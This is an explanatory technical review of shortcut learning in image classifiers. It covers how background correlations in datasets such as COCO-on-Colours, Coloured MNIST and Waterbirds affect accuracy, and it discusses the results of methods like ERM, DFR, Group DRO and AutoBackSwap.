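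Worst-group accuracy also becomes noisy when there are many groups. COCO-on-Colours has 72 wrong pairings of nine classes with nine colors, but only 900 recombined test images, or about 12 for each pairing. Even if a network was right half the time on every pairing, in about three test sets out of four it would get two or fewer out of 12 on at least one of them. Its measured worst-group accuracy would then be 17% or lower by chance. This noise is much smaller on Waterbirds, which has only four groups. Waterbirds has no unseen backgrounds, as *Spawrious* (2023) points out, so worst-group accuracy on it doesn't measure how well a network handles new ones.

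### What ordinary training scored

Ahmed and colleagues trained a four-layer network on their digits and a larger residual network on the two COCO datasets, in each case with plain ERM as the baseline. These are the average accuracies over five runs:

| Dataset | In-distribution | Unseen backgrounds | Recombined backgrounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured MNIST | 99.6% | 53.3% | 38.7% |
| COCO-on-Colours | 90.6% | 26.8% | 1.1% |
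| COCO-on-Places | 81.1% | 45.3% | 29.2% |

With nine classes, random guessing would label about 100 of the 900 objects correctly (11%), but the trained network labeled only about ten correctly (1.1%) when the colors were recombined. A network that merely failed to recognize the objects would score near 11%. To score so far below chance, the network must have been misled by something in the images, and the only consistent feature of these images is a color that belongs to another class. Ahmed and colleagues don't report which wrong labels the network gave, but the background-following rate must have been high.

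*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that ERM can fail for the same reason on medical data. The paper added an artificial correlation to the data and flipped it at test time. When the correlation was extreme, ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance.

Yet the network on COCO-on-Colours had learned something about the objects. Color alone gives the right answer for the 80% of in-distribution images that show their class's biasing color, and guessing on the rest brings the total to about 82%. The network scored 90.6%, or about 815 of 900 images. Even if it was right on all 720 images with a biasing color, it must also have been right on at least 95 of the 180 with a minority color. That is 53%, compared with 11% for guessing. Minority colors don't predict the class, so the network must have used the objects in those images.

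These numbers suggest that the network answers with the color's class when it sees one of the nine biasing colors, and otherwise uses the object. This rule fits the training data well because the biasing colors never appear there behind the wrong object. In recombined images they always do, so the rule always gives the wrong answer. A score of 1.1% therefore shows that color overrides shape, and doesn't mean that the network failed to learn shape.

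The same arithmetic shows how much an unfamiliar background can lower accuracy. On Coloured MNIST, 99.6% in-distribution accuracy means that the network read at least 98% of the digits in minority colors correctly. Its accuracy on unseen colors was only 53.3%, even though minority colors are just as uninformative. On COCO-on-Colours, accuracy was at least 53% on minority colors and 26.8% on unseen ones. The unseen-background score therefore understates how well these networks recognize objects on familiar but uninformative backgrounds. Part of the loss may come from unseen colors that resemble a biasing color, which the 50-unit rule allows. The 26.8% figure also has a margin of nearly five points, the largest in the table.

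The COCO-on-Places results are harder to interpret. Perfect recognition of the scenes alone would earn slightly more than the network's in-distribution score of 81.1%, so that score doesn't show whether the network recognized the objects. Its scores on recombined and unseen scenes show that it did to some extent, since both are well above chance. Accuracy was 16 points lower on recombined scenes than on unseen ones, so misleading scenes did more harm than unfamiliar ones. The network still relied less on scenes than on plain colors, and the digits-on-photographs experiment, covered later, offers evidence about why.

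Random pairing would have hidden the most striking result in the table. If the COCO-on-Colours network were right on nearly every object that stands on its own color, it would still score only about 12% when the nine biasing colors appeared at random. That is hardly different from guessing, so a reader might miss that the network had learned the colors almost perfectly.

The motorcycle test measures confidence and gives a similar result. Ahmed and colleagues mix the 100 motorcycles, shown on familiar colors, with the 900 known objects on unseen colors, and rank all 1,000 images from least to most confident. A good classifier would rank the motorcycles first. The score is average precision, which is the share of motorcycles among the images down to each motorcycle in the ranking, averaged over all 100 motorcycles. A random order scores about 10%, and the lowest possible score, 5.2%, comes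 from ranking all the motorcycles last. ERM scored 5.5% on COCO-on-Colours, 7.7% on the digit version, which holds out the zeros, and 9.2% on COCO-on-Places. So the network was generally more confident about motorcycles on familiar colors than about dogs and buses on unfamiliar ones.

The groups in that ranking differ in both object and background. A model would score lower if it gave high confidence to motorcycles or low confidence to known objects on unfamiliar colors. Ahmed and colleagues chose this comparison knowing that it makes the task harder than usual. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) explains theoretically why relying on the environment makes new objects hard to detect. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) distinguishes inputs with familiar backgrounds from those that share neither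 object nor context with the training data, and proposes a detector that needs no background labels.

### Benchmarks on which both accuracies rise together

The collapse on COCO-on-Colours contrasts with results from domain generalization, which studies how well models work on data from new sources, such as a different hospital or artistic style. If shortcuts do serious harm there, methods designed to suppress them should beat ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM). *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented ERM matched the best methods on every dataset. The paper's test suite, DomainBed, became a standard.

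Researchers also noticed that models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually have higher accuracy on the shifted data, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Formally, there is a slope $c$ and a small tolerance $\epsilon$ such that every model $f$ satisfies

$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)) - c\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f))\big| \le \epsilon.$$

ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and it magnifies differences near 0% and 100%. When $c$ is positive, models that do better on familiar data also do better on shifted data, and shortcuts appear to be a minor problem.

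Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the benchmarks may be at fault. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on a shortcut, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. An earlier workshop version, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives a condition that applies directly to composite images. The link between the shortcut and the label must reverse at test time, or become much weaker relative to the noise. Most of the leading datasets that Salaudeen and colleagues audited still showed accuracy on the line, so a model could use every correlation in the training data and do well on them.

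The design of these datasets supports the argument. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) observes that in standard collections such as Office and VLCS, the features that mark a source don't correlate with the classes, so a network that learns a source's style can't use it to infer the label. *Spawrious* makes a similar point about the satellite images in WILDS, another standard suite, where the test images come from later years but don't reverse a correlation from training. COCO-on-Colours does break a training correlation, and results on it look very different. In the main comparison by Ahmed and colleagues, the four training methods that scored above 90% in-distribution scored below 3% on recombined colors, while three that scored in the low forties in-distribution scored above 40% on recombined colors. When they tuned the methods on other validation images, some that stayed above 90% in-distribution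 improved on recombined colors, but none of these did better than guessing.

But the inference is much weaker in the other direction. Suppose a group of models all follow the background half the time and differ only in how accurately they recognize objects, from 50% to 90%. By the formula for Models A and B, with $m = 0.8$ in-distribution and $m = 0$ on recombined images, their in-distribution accuracy rises from 65% to 85% and their recombined accuracy from 25% to 45%. The two rise together even though every model relies heavily on the shortcut and loses accuracy on recombined images because of it.

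If object recognition is instead held at 70% and the models differ in how often they follow the background, from never to half the time, in-distribution accuracy rises from 70% to 75% while recombined accuracy falls from 70% to 35%. If object recognition is 90%, both accuracies fall as background use increases, and the correlation is positive again. The sign of the correlation therefore depends on which models are compared and on whether the object or the background is the more reliable guide in training. A negative correlation is good evidence that the models with higher in-distribution accuracy learned something harmful, but a positive one doesn't show that they avoided shortcuts or that the test contained none.

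Experiments on Colored MNIST support this caution. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) tested networks on correctly labeled images in which color and digit were less strongly linked than in training. In-distribution and shifted accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but one rose as the other fell when many were, possibly because wrong labels make the digit's shape a less reliable guide than its color. Memorization also matters, at least on the satellite images from WILDS, where noisy labels made the correlation between the two accuracies negative unless the researchers stopped training before the networks had fitted every wrong label. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues could reply that the color link wasn't weakened enough to meet their condition. Even so, anyone who classifies benchmarks by this correlation has to take label noise and training time into account.

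*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds that several benchmarks with accuracy on the line contain cases where spurious correlations are harmful, but averaging over all the test images hides them. This suggests that Salaudeen went too far in *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a Stanford HAI article about the earlier research, where he made the stronger claim that such benchmarks "do not contain spurious correlations that models should ignore."

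One of the benchmarks is a version of the camera-trap data from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, with three locations for training and a fourth for testing. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained 2,980 models and recorded which test images each one classified correctly. They then searched for a subset of test images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse, and checked the result on models they hadn't used in the search. The correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy at the fourth location was 0.89 over all 6,122 test images, but −0.77 on a selected subset of up to 1,000.

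A search for negative correlations might be expected to find some, so its results need controls. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the images that models misclassified most often, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The size of the subsets with a negative correlation also varies widely between datasets. In a chest X-ray dataset, a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total, had a correlation of −0.60. In PACS, which tests on sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons, only subsets of a few hundred of the 3,929 images could have a clearly negative correlation.

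Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation could be considered not spurious if it helps on the shifted data as a whole. They reply that a model can improve on average while failing a particular group of patients. That is a good reason to look at subsets, but the method doesn't identify which cue failed. For example, the selected camera-trap images differ from the excluded ones in lighting, pose and background. The selected images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded ones tend to show bobcats in the center of the frame by daylight.

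## How strongly backgrounds predict labels in training, and the role of exceptions

The bias degree alone doesn't determine how much a network relies on the background. On Coloured MNIST, Ahmed and colleagues kept every digit in its own color in 80% of its images and changed only the colors of the other 20%. This raised accuracy on recombined colors from 38.7% to 97.6%.

### Why training favors the background

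A plain color is an easier cue than the shape of a dog. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define the simpler cue as the one that needs fewer linear pieces in its decision boundary. In their artificial examples, each of many coordinates separates two classes on its own. One coordinate needs only a single threshold, but along each of the others the classes alternate in five or seven bands, so a classifier needs several thresholds.

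Networks trained on this data used only the simplest coordinate, even when there were 249 more complex ones. Shuffling the complex coordinates among the test examples did not change the predictions, while shuffling the simple one reduced performance to chance. Yet the networks learned the complex coordinates perfectly when Shah and colleagues removed the simple one. The same thing happened with images of a handwritten digit above a photograph, always a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck. Four standard architectures ignored the photographs, although one of them could classify 95.4% correctly from the photographs alone.

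This preference for simple cues is known as simplicity bias, and it can persist even when the simple cue has exceptions. In another experiment, the simple coordinate was uninformative for 10% of the examples, so following it gave the right answer 95% of the time. Each seven-band coordinate still predicted the label perfectly, but the networks used only the simple one. They scored about 95% on new examples and at least 98% on the training examples, so they had memorized most of the exceptions instead of learning the bands.

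The network trained on COCO-on-Colours did better, since it recognized many of the objects on minority colors. Alternating bands are probably a harder test than objects such as dogs and buses.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove in what order a two-layer network learns features when trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. The true label depends on whether two input coordinates have the same sign, so neither predicts the label on its own. A third coordinate matches the label in most examples.

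The network learns the third coordinate first, and its weight grows exponentially. Once the network fits the majority examples well, their losses are small, so they contribute little to further learning, including of the true rule. If the share of exceptions shrinks toward zero as the number of coordinates grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens even with about enough training for the network to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that, with a fixed share of exceptions, the network eventually learns the true rule too but keeps the shortcut. The COCO-on-Colours results look much like this fixed-share case.

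A cue's strength also matters. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition under which a network learns the shortcut faster than the object early in training:

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c.$$

Here $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the shortcut and the object cue, and $\alpha$ measures how often the shortcut agrees with the label. At 80% agreement, the shortcut has to be more than 1.67 times as strong as the object cue.

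A network doesn't always learn the background first. On Waterbirds, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a model initially fitted the true labels faster than the backgrounds, because it began by classifying every bird as a landbird. Of the training birds, 77% are landbirds and 74% appear on land, so this prediction matched the labels slightly more often than the backgrounds.

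### Two ways a partial correlation distorts training

A classifier can use the background even when the object is just as simple a cue and more reliable, which simplicity bias doesn't explain. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied linear classifiers on such tasks and found two causes, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

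Geometric skew arises because some objects are harder to recognize than others. It affects the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Under certain conditions, gradient descent approaches this classifier as training continues indefinitely.

Suppose that positive scores mean "cow" and negative scores mean "camel". Grass contributes +1 and sand −1. Most cows have an object value of 1, but a few odd-looking ones have only 0.25, and camels mirror these values. The object separates the classes perfectly, but a classifier that used nothing else would need a weight of 4 to give the odd cows a score of 1. Suppose also that the minority images are so few that none of them shows an odd-looking animal. The max-margin classifier then minimizes $w_o^2 + w_b^2$, where $w_o$ is the weight on the object and $w_b$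 the weight on the background, subject to

$$0.25\,w_o + w_b \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad w_o - w_b \ge 1.$$

The first condition applies to odd cows on grass and the second to ordinary cows on sand. The solution is $w_o = 1.6$ and $w_b = 0.6$. An odd cow on grass scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, but the same cow on sand scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the classifier labels it a camel.

Nagarajan and colleagues observed on real images that the max-margin classifier needs larger weights as the training set grows, and they suspect that larger sets simply contain more hard examples. The few minority images are therefore cheap to fit using the object, while the background takes care of the many majority images. Let $r$ be the size of the object weights needed for the minority images alone, divided by the size needed for all the images. With backgrounds of ±1, the background weight satisfies

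$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_b \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

As the correlation becomes complete, $r$ approaches 0 and the lower limit approaches 1. When the minority is nearly as hard to fit as the whole set, $r$ is close to 1 and the upper limit is close to 0.

Statistical skew needs no hard examples. Let every object value be ±1, and let the background match the class in a share $p$ of the images. The max-margin classifier now ignores the background, but a classifier trained for a limited time doesn't. At the start all the images have the same loss, so they all influence the weights equally. They push the object weight up by 1 unit and the background weight by $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is 0.6 at 80%. With the exponential loss that Nagarajan and colleagues use, which behaves much like cross-entropy, the weights after training time $t$ satisfy

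$$w_o + w_b = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad w_o - w_b = \ln\big(1 + 2(1-p)t\big).$$

The background weight rises toward $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of training images whose background matches the label, and never falls. This limit is 0.69 at 80%, 1.10 at 90% and 2.30 at 99%. The object weight keeps growing, so the background matters less by comparison, but this happens extremely slowly because the growth is logarithmic.

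In this example the model still labels the minority images correctly, because $w_o - w_b$ is positive, and it would make mistakes only if the background were stronger. If the backgrounds contribute ±2 instead of ±1, a minority image has a score proportional to 1 − 0.6 × 4 = −1.4 after the first step, so the model mislabels it, and only later steps can correct the error.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a balanced set in which each image appeared once with a cue that agreed with its label and once with a cue that didn't. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so they don't change the max-margin boundary. But networks trained on the duplicated set still relied more on the cue, both on digits and on small photographs with a colored line added.

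### Exceptions that contradict the color rule

In the linear example, every exception shows the other class's background and so pushes the background weight down. A neutral background contributes 0, so an exception with one trains only the object weight. The two versions of Coloured MNIST differ in the same way.

The colors of the minority digits affect how well a network can fit the training set using only color. If the minority digits have colors of their own, every red digit is a 3, and the network can fit all the red images without error. It then has loss only on the minority images, where it has to guess among nine digits. The loss is $\ln 9 = 2.20$ on each of these images, or 0.44 averaged over the training set. If the minority digits instead use the other digits' colors in equal numbers, only 80% of the red digits are 3s. For a red image, a color-only network does best by giving "3"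 a probability of 0.8 and each other digit 0.025, and its average loss is 0.92. It makes mistakes on every color and can correct them only by using the digit's shape.

Confident mistakes also have a large influence on training. With cross-entropy, each image pushes the output for a class up or down in proportion to the error in that class's probability. Suppose the network gives "3" a probability of 0.99 for every red image. A red 7 then pushes the output for "3" down by 0.99, while a red 3 pushes it up by only 0.01, so one exception balances 99 ordinary images. Ahmed and colleagues call these pushes "corrective gradients" and attribute the results below to them.

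| Minority digits | In-distribution | Unseen colors | Recombined colors | Anomaly detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In ten separate colors | 99.6% | 53.3% | 38.7% | 7.7% |
| In other digits' colors | 98.7% | 85.1% | 97.6% | 46.6% |

The 97.6% accuracy on the recombined test is less surprising because the training set now includes digits in other digits' colors, so the test's combinations are no longer new. The result on unseen colors is better evidence that the network learned to disregard color, since neither version of the training set contains those colors. Accuracy there rose by 32 points but remained well below 98.7%. The network also became much less confident about the held-out zeros, as measured by the anomaly-detection score. In-distribution accuracy fell by less than one point.

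However, Ahmed and colleagues report this comparison only for digits, which are easy to recognize. When objects are harder to recognize, a network may memorize the images that contradict the correlation. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found several cases in which networks classified every minority training image correctly but had a worst-group accuracy below 10% on new data. The problem was worse when the correlation was stronger or the misleading cue was very simple, such as background brightness.

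### Raising the bias degree

The number of contradictory exceptions matters too, even for digits. Xu and Jaakkola trained networks on ten digits in two environments. In one, every digit had the color assigned to its class (a bias degree of 100%), and in the other the bias degree was between 85% and 95%. If the exceptions draw their colors at random, only 2% to 7% of all training images contradict the color rule. In one comparison under random pairing, ERM scored 57%, compared with 98% when the digits' colors were unrelated to their classes.

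Their SceneCOCO experiment varies the bias more systematically. In the first training environment, 90% of images show the scene paired with their class. In the second, that share rises from 50% to 80%, which cuts the share of images showing another class's scene by about half across both environments. The test pairs objects and scenes at random. All seven training methods became less accurate as the second environment became more biased.

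As the bias degree rises, exceptions become rarer and the gap between the environments narrows from 40 points to 10. ERM doesn't use that gap, so its decline must come from the changed mix of images. Methods that do use it have both fewer exceptions to learn from and a smaller difference to detect, and the results don't separate the two effects.

Changing the objects' colors as well lowered every method's accuracy further. The linear example suggests that this happened because a bus in an unfamiliar color, like the odd-looking cow, provides weaker evidence of its class, which a misleading background can more easily outweigh.

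### Training without any exceptions

At a bias degree of 100%, with a separate background for each class, every cow appears on grass and no other class does. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background therefore make identical predictions on the whole training set, so the labels provide no basis for choosing between them.

The linear example has an exact solution in this case. If objects and backgrounds both contribute ±1, the two weights stay equal throughout training, and a cow on sand scores exactly zero. If backgrounds contribute ±2, the classifier labels the cow a camel, and if they contribute ±0.5, it labels it a cow. The stronger cue determines the label here, whereas in Shah and colleagues' networks the simpler cue did. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that methods for making predictions consistent across groups can't work when the correlation has no exceptions.

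In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) tested this on Waterbirds by removing the 240 minority images, 5% of the training set. They used a standard network, ResNet-50, pretrained on other images. The table gives worst-group accuracy for four existing methods and for their own, AutoBackSwap.

| Training method | With minority images | Without minority images |
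| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | about 93% | about 92% |

A classifier that used only the background would have a worst-group accuracy of 0%, so the ERM model, with 33.4%, made some use of the birds. The model's pretraining on other images may have helped, and a network trained from scratch could do worse.

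Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the features that a network has learned and retrains only its last layer, using a set of images balanced across the groups. It assumes that the network has learned features of the object but that its last layer gives them too little weight. The 90.7% result supports this assumption, because retraining one layer was enough to make the network use the bird features it had already learned. But the set can't be balanced without images of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. In the remaining images, the bird and the background both predict the label, so a last layer that uses either one fits them equally well.

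Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested when they introduced Waterbirds, concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, but it can't do this for a group with no training images. Roder and Schweighofer found that, without minority images in the training set, adding blended images, pasted patches and random color changes to ERM lowered worst-group accuracy to 15.9%.

### Making the missing combinations

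AutoBackSwap creates the absent combinations from the images that remain:

1. A small detector network marks which parts of each training image belong to the bird.
2. An image-generation model fills the hole left by the bird, which produces a complete background.
3. The program pastes each bird onto a background from another image, after resizing, shifting or rotating it, and the classifier trains on the result.

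AutoBackSwap doesn't need background labels. It picks a class at random and then takes a background from an image of that class. Since all the remaining landbirds are on land and all the waterbirds are on water, each bird is about equally likely to be placed on either background. This removes the complete correlation between bird type and background from the training set.

The information used to favor the bird over the background comes from outside the class labels. For Waterbirds, people marked which patches of a 16-by-16 grid contained the bird in 287 images. The generation model had been trained elsewhere. Most importantly, Roder and Schweighofer decided in advance that the background should be ignored. Their method would not help against a shortcut within the object, such as its color.

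How the birds are marked matters more than the quality of the backgrounds. Performance dropped sharply when the marked patches left out parts of the bird, but only slightly when they included some of its surroundings. Filling the hole with the image's average color instead of generated scenery lowered performance by about two points. Without the minority images, Chang and colleagues' method scored 13 points lower than AutoBackSwap even though it had the exact outline of every training bird, so precise outlines alone don't account for the result.

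Spurious Vehicles is another dataset without exceptions, in which four types of vehicle switch surroundings between training and testing. ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 9.5%, compared with 87.2% for AutoBackSwap and 90.1% for a version given exact outlines. AutoBackSwap also beat ERM on this measure in five of the six versions of Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of dogs. In the sixth they were almost level, at 88.9% and 89.1%. The pasted images can look unrealistic, with animals in implausible places, but in these experiments the benefit of new combinations of objects and backgrounds outweighed the lack of realism.

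### Unfamiliar objects on familiar backgrounds

The motorcycle test measured confidence about unfamiliar objects at only one bias degree. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* varied the correlation by training networks on versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 70% or 90% of each class had the matching background. There are two backgrounds, so 50% means no correlation. The researchers set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary Waterbirds images, then counted how many unfamiliar pictures also passed, since a good detector would reject nearly all of them.

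| Matching backgrounds in training | Land and water scenes without birds | Other scenes (iSUN) | House numbers (SVHN) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.7% | 15.3% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 43.2% | 25.5% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 57.4% | 43.9% |

The increase for land and water scenes is uncertain, because the standard deviation across the four runs was 12 to 13 points, nearly as large as the increase. Most of these scenes passed even without a correlation, so familiar scenery is hard to reject regardless. The increases were larger and steadier for pictures unrelated to birds, land or water.

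The labels given to scenes without birds are more direct evidence that the networks relied on the background. On average, the networks labeled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds.

A better detector solves only part of the problem. At 70% matching backgrounds, the researchers replaced the network's confidence with a measure of the distance between an image's internal features and those of the training classes. This cut the share of unrelated pictures that passed from 47.5% to 0.8%, but the share of land and water scenes fell only from 74.7% to 69.4%. These scenes have features close to those of the training images because the scenery is the same, so a detector that uses the features has little basis for distinguishing an empty lake from a lake with a duck.

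## Plain colors, scenery and the number of backgrounds

The bias degree measures how often a background agrees with the label, but not how hard the background is to recognize. COCO-on-Colours and COCO-on-Places have the same bias degree, but a flat color is much easier to recognize than a scene. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these two properties predictivity and availability. Predictivity is the probability that a cue gives the right label when used alone. Availability is whatever makes a network use a cue more than statistics alone would justify.

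### Varying predictivity and availability separately

Hermann and colleagues built artificial data in which they could set each property independently. Every example belongs to class $y = +1$ or $y = -1$ and has two hidden numbers, a core value $z_c$ and a shortcut value $z_s$. Each number follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centered at $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. Its predictivity is therefore

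$$\rho = \Pr\big(y = \operatorname{sign}(z)\big) = \Phi(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The network doesn't receive the two numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 values,

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut's contribution larger without adding any information about the label, so an ideal classifier would not change its decisions.

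The core cue was right 90% of the time. When the shortcut was equally predictive but had a larger $\alpha$, eight-layer networks relied on it more than the statistically best classifier did. When $\alpha$ was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut than on the core cue, even if the shortcut was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias. Networks without nonlinear steps had little bias, so a large $\alpha$ alone doesn't cause it.

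For a very wide two-layer network with a common kind of nonlinear unit, Hermann and colleagues derive a simple rule, using several approximations. The network is more sensitive to the shortcut when

$$\alpha_s \mu_s > \alpha_c \mu_c.$$

A predictivity of 90% corresponds to $\mu = 1.28$, and 80% corresponds to $\mu = 0.84$. By this rule, a cue that is right 80% of the time outweighs one that is right 90% of the time if its $\alpha$ is more than about 1.5 times as large.

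In images, the area that a cue covers works much like $\alpha$. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colors encoded the two hidden numbers, and enlarged the circle from 400 pixels up to 2,000. The bigger the circle, the more a ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied on the circle's color. When the circle was four times its original size, the network was biased toward it even if the square was more predictive. Both cues were colors, so only their size can explain the difference. In COCO-on-Colours, the background covers about 30 times as many pixels as the smallest object allowed.

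The team also altered the backgrounds of Waterbirds images and tested networks on birds against the other class's background. Accuracy rose when the training images had larger birds, backgrounds with missing patches, or grayscale backgrounds. Blurring the background or adding noise to it also made networks rely more on the bird. Larger birds could have raised accuracy just by being easier to see, but the other changes left the bird untouched. The team found similar effects in a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, for which they trained only a new last layer.

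A flat color can be a strong cue even though blurring weakens scenery as a cue. Photographs of land and water overlap in color, so some of the evidence that distinguishes them is in the detail, which blurring removes. Blurring removes nothing from a flat color because it has no detail.

### Cues that predict the label equally well

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) made all the cues equally predictive. They used three classes of simple shapes on a black background. In one experiment, each class had its own color, shape, size and orientation, so any of the four cues was enough to label every training image. The test images mixed the cues in all combinations, and the researchers counted how often a network's answer matched each cue.

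All three types of network tested followed color nearly 100% of the time. For two of them, a plain feedforward network and a vision transformer, agreement with the other cues fell to 33.3%, the chance level for three classes. The third, a ResNet-20, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When color was not available as a cue, the networks followed size instead.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by how complicated a function each cue requires. They looked for the smallest version of ResNet-20 that could learn each cue with a training error below 1%. Color needed about 1,200 parameters (adjustable numbers), size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. They argue that far more settings of a network's parameters produce simple functions than complicated ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. They also took networks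 that used shape, size or orientation, disturbed their parameters and retrained them on images in which all the cues agreed. The larger the disturbance, the more the retrained networks used color.

The color in these images belonged to a small object, so color can be an easy cue even when it covers little of the picture. A flat background has the same advantage and also covers a large area.

Networks do not always use color as a shortcut, however. In *DiagViB-6*, Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021) drew textured digits on a gray background and varied six properties: position, hue, lightness, size, shape and texture. They trained networks to name one property while a second was completely correlated with it. A ResNet-18 used position as a shortcut for every other property and never used texture as one. The textures were hard to learn even without a shortcut present; the network named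 them correctly only 62% of the time, compared with at least 99% for the other properties. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet used position less often and sometimes used hue instead.

Eulig and colleagues warn that they chose the categories within each property by intuition, so their ranking doesn't show how strong a shortcut each property is in general. A texture such as a bamboo forest could be much easier to learn than the ones they used. A few exceptions in the training data can also remove the advantage of an easy cue. When hue was completely correlated with shape in training, ResNet-18 classified none of the shapes correctly on new combinations, but it classified 98% correctly when 5% of the training images were exceptions.

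### Flat colors, chosen scenes and ordinary scenery

Ahmed and colleagues describe COCO-on-Colours as the most extreme of their datasets because its backgrounds are so much simpler than its objects. Every boat on its biasing background has the same dark green behind it, so a network can identify the color from any pixel the boat doesn't cover, without comparing pixels or learning what several greens have in common.

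The scenes in COCO-on-Places are less uniform than plain colors, but Ahmed and colleagues chose them for their obvious color or texture. A rough average color or a repeated pattern may therefore be enough to recognize a ball pit or a bamboo forest. Ordinary scenery is probably harder to use as a cue, because many places have no distinctive color or texture and the same street can appear behind a bus, a truck or a dog. This is an inference, since Ahmed and colleagues didn't test the same objects on unselected scenes.

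After training a network for one pass through the data, Ahmed and colleagues used its internal features to sort the training images into those with a biasing background and those without. The sorting was 98.2% accurate on COCO-on-Colours and 80.4% accurate on COCO-on-Places. In both datasets, 80% of the images have a biasing background, so putting every image in that group would be 80% accurate. After one pass, the network's features therefore seem to have separated biasing backgrounds from the others almost perfectly for colors and hardly at all for scenes. The weak result on scenes may be partly due to the sorting program, which Ahmed and colleagues designed using colored digits.

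This fits the final accuracies on recombined backgrounds, which are 1.1% for colors and 29.2% for scenes. But the datasets also differ in other ways. The minority images show ten colors but only four scenes, and an object is easier to make out on a flat color than among trees. A cleaner test would keep the objects and the type of background the same and vary only how many backgrounds each class has.

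### Digits on 1 to 64 photographs per class

In the Delft University of Technology bachelor's thesis *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) placed black silhouettes of MNIST digits on photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color pictures. Each of the ten digits has its own set of $N$ photographs, shared with no other digit, where $N$ is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. The photographs therefore predict the label perfectly at every $N$, and changing $N$ changes only their availability.

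The photographs in a set are chosen at random and have no common subject, so to use them a network must learn each one separately, 10 photographs at $N = 1$ and 640 at $N = 64$. Each photograph also appears less often as $N$ grows, because the number of digits stays the same. With about 5,400 training digits per class, a photograph appears behind roughly 680 digits at $N = 8$ and 85 at $N = 64$. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of greater variety from those of less repetition.

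Hidayat tested the networks on new digits in front of familiar photographs, first with the sets of photographs assigned to the same digits as in training, then with the sets reassigned among the digits. Another test used photographs absent from training. The main network was LeNet, a small 1990s design with about 62,000 parameters. Its training loss was the squared difference between its ten outputs and the target values, which were 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others.

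In-distribution accuracy was high at every $N$, but accuracy on the recombined photographs depended heavily on $N$. With very few photographs per digit, the network nearly always named the digit the photograph belonged to. It recognized 37.5% of digits at $N = 4$, 71.3% at $N = 8$ and more than 91% from $N = 32$ up. As a control, Hidayat trained LeNet on digits without backgrounds. It scored about 94%, so the digits were recognizable and the failures at small $N$ came from the photographs.

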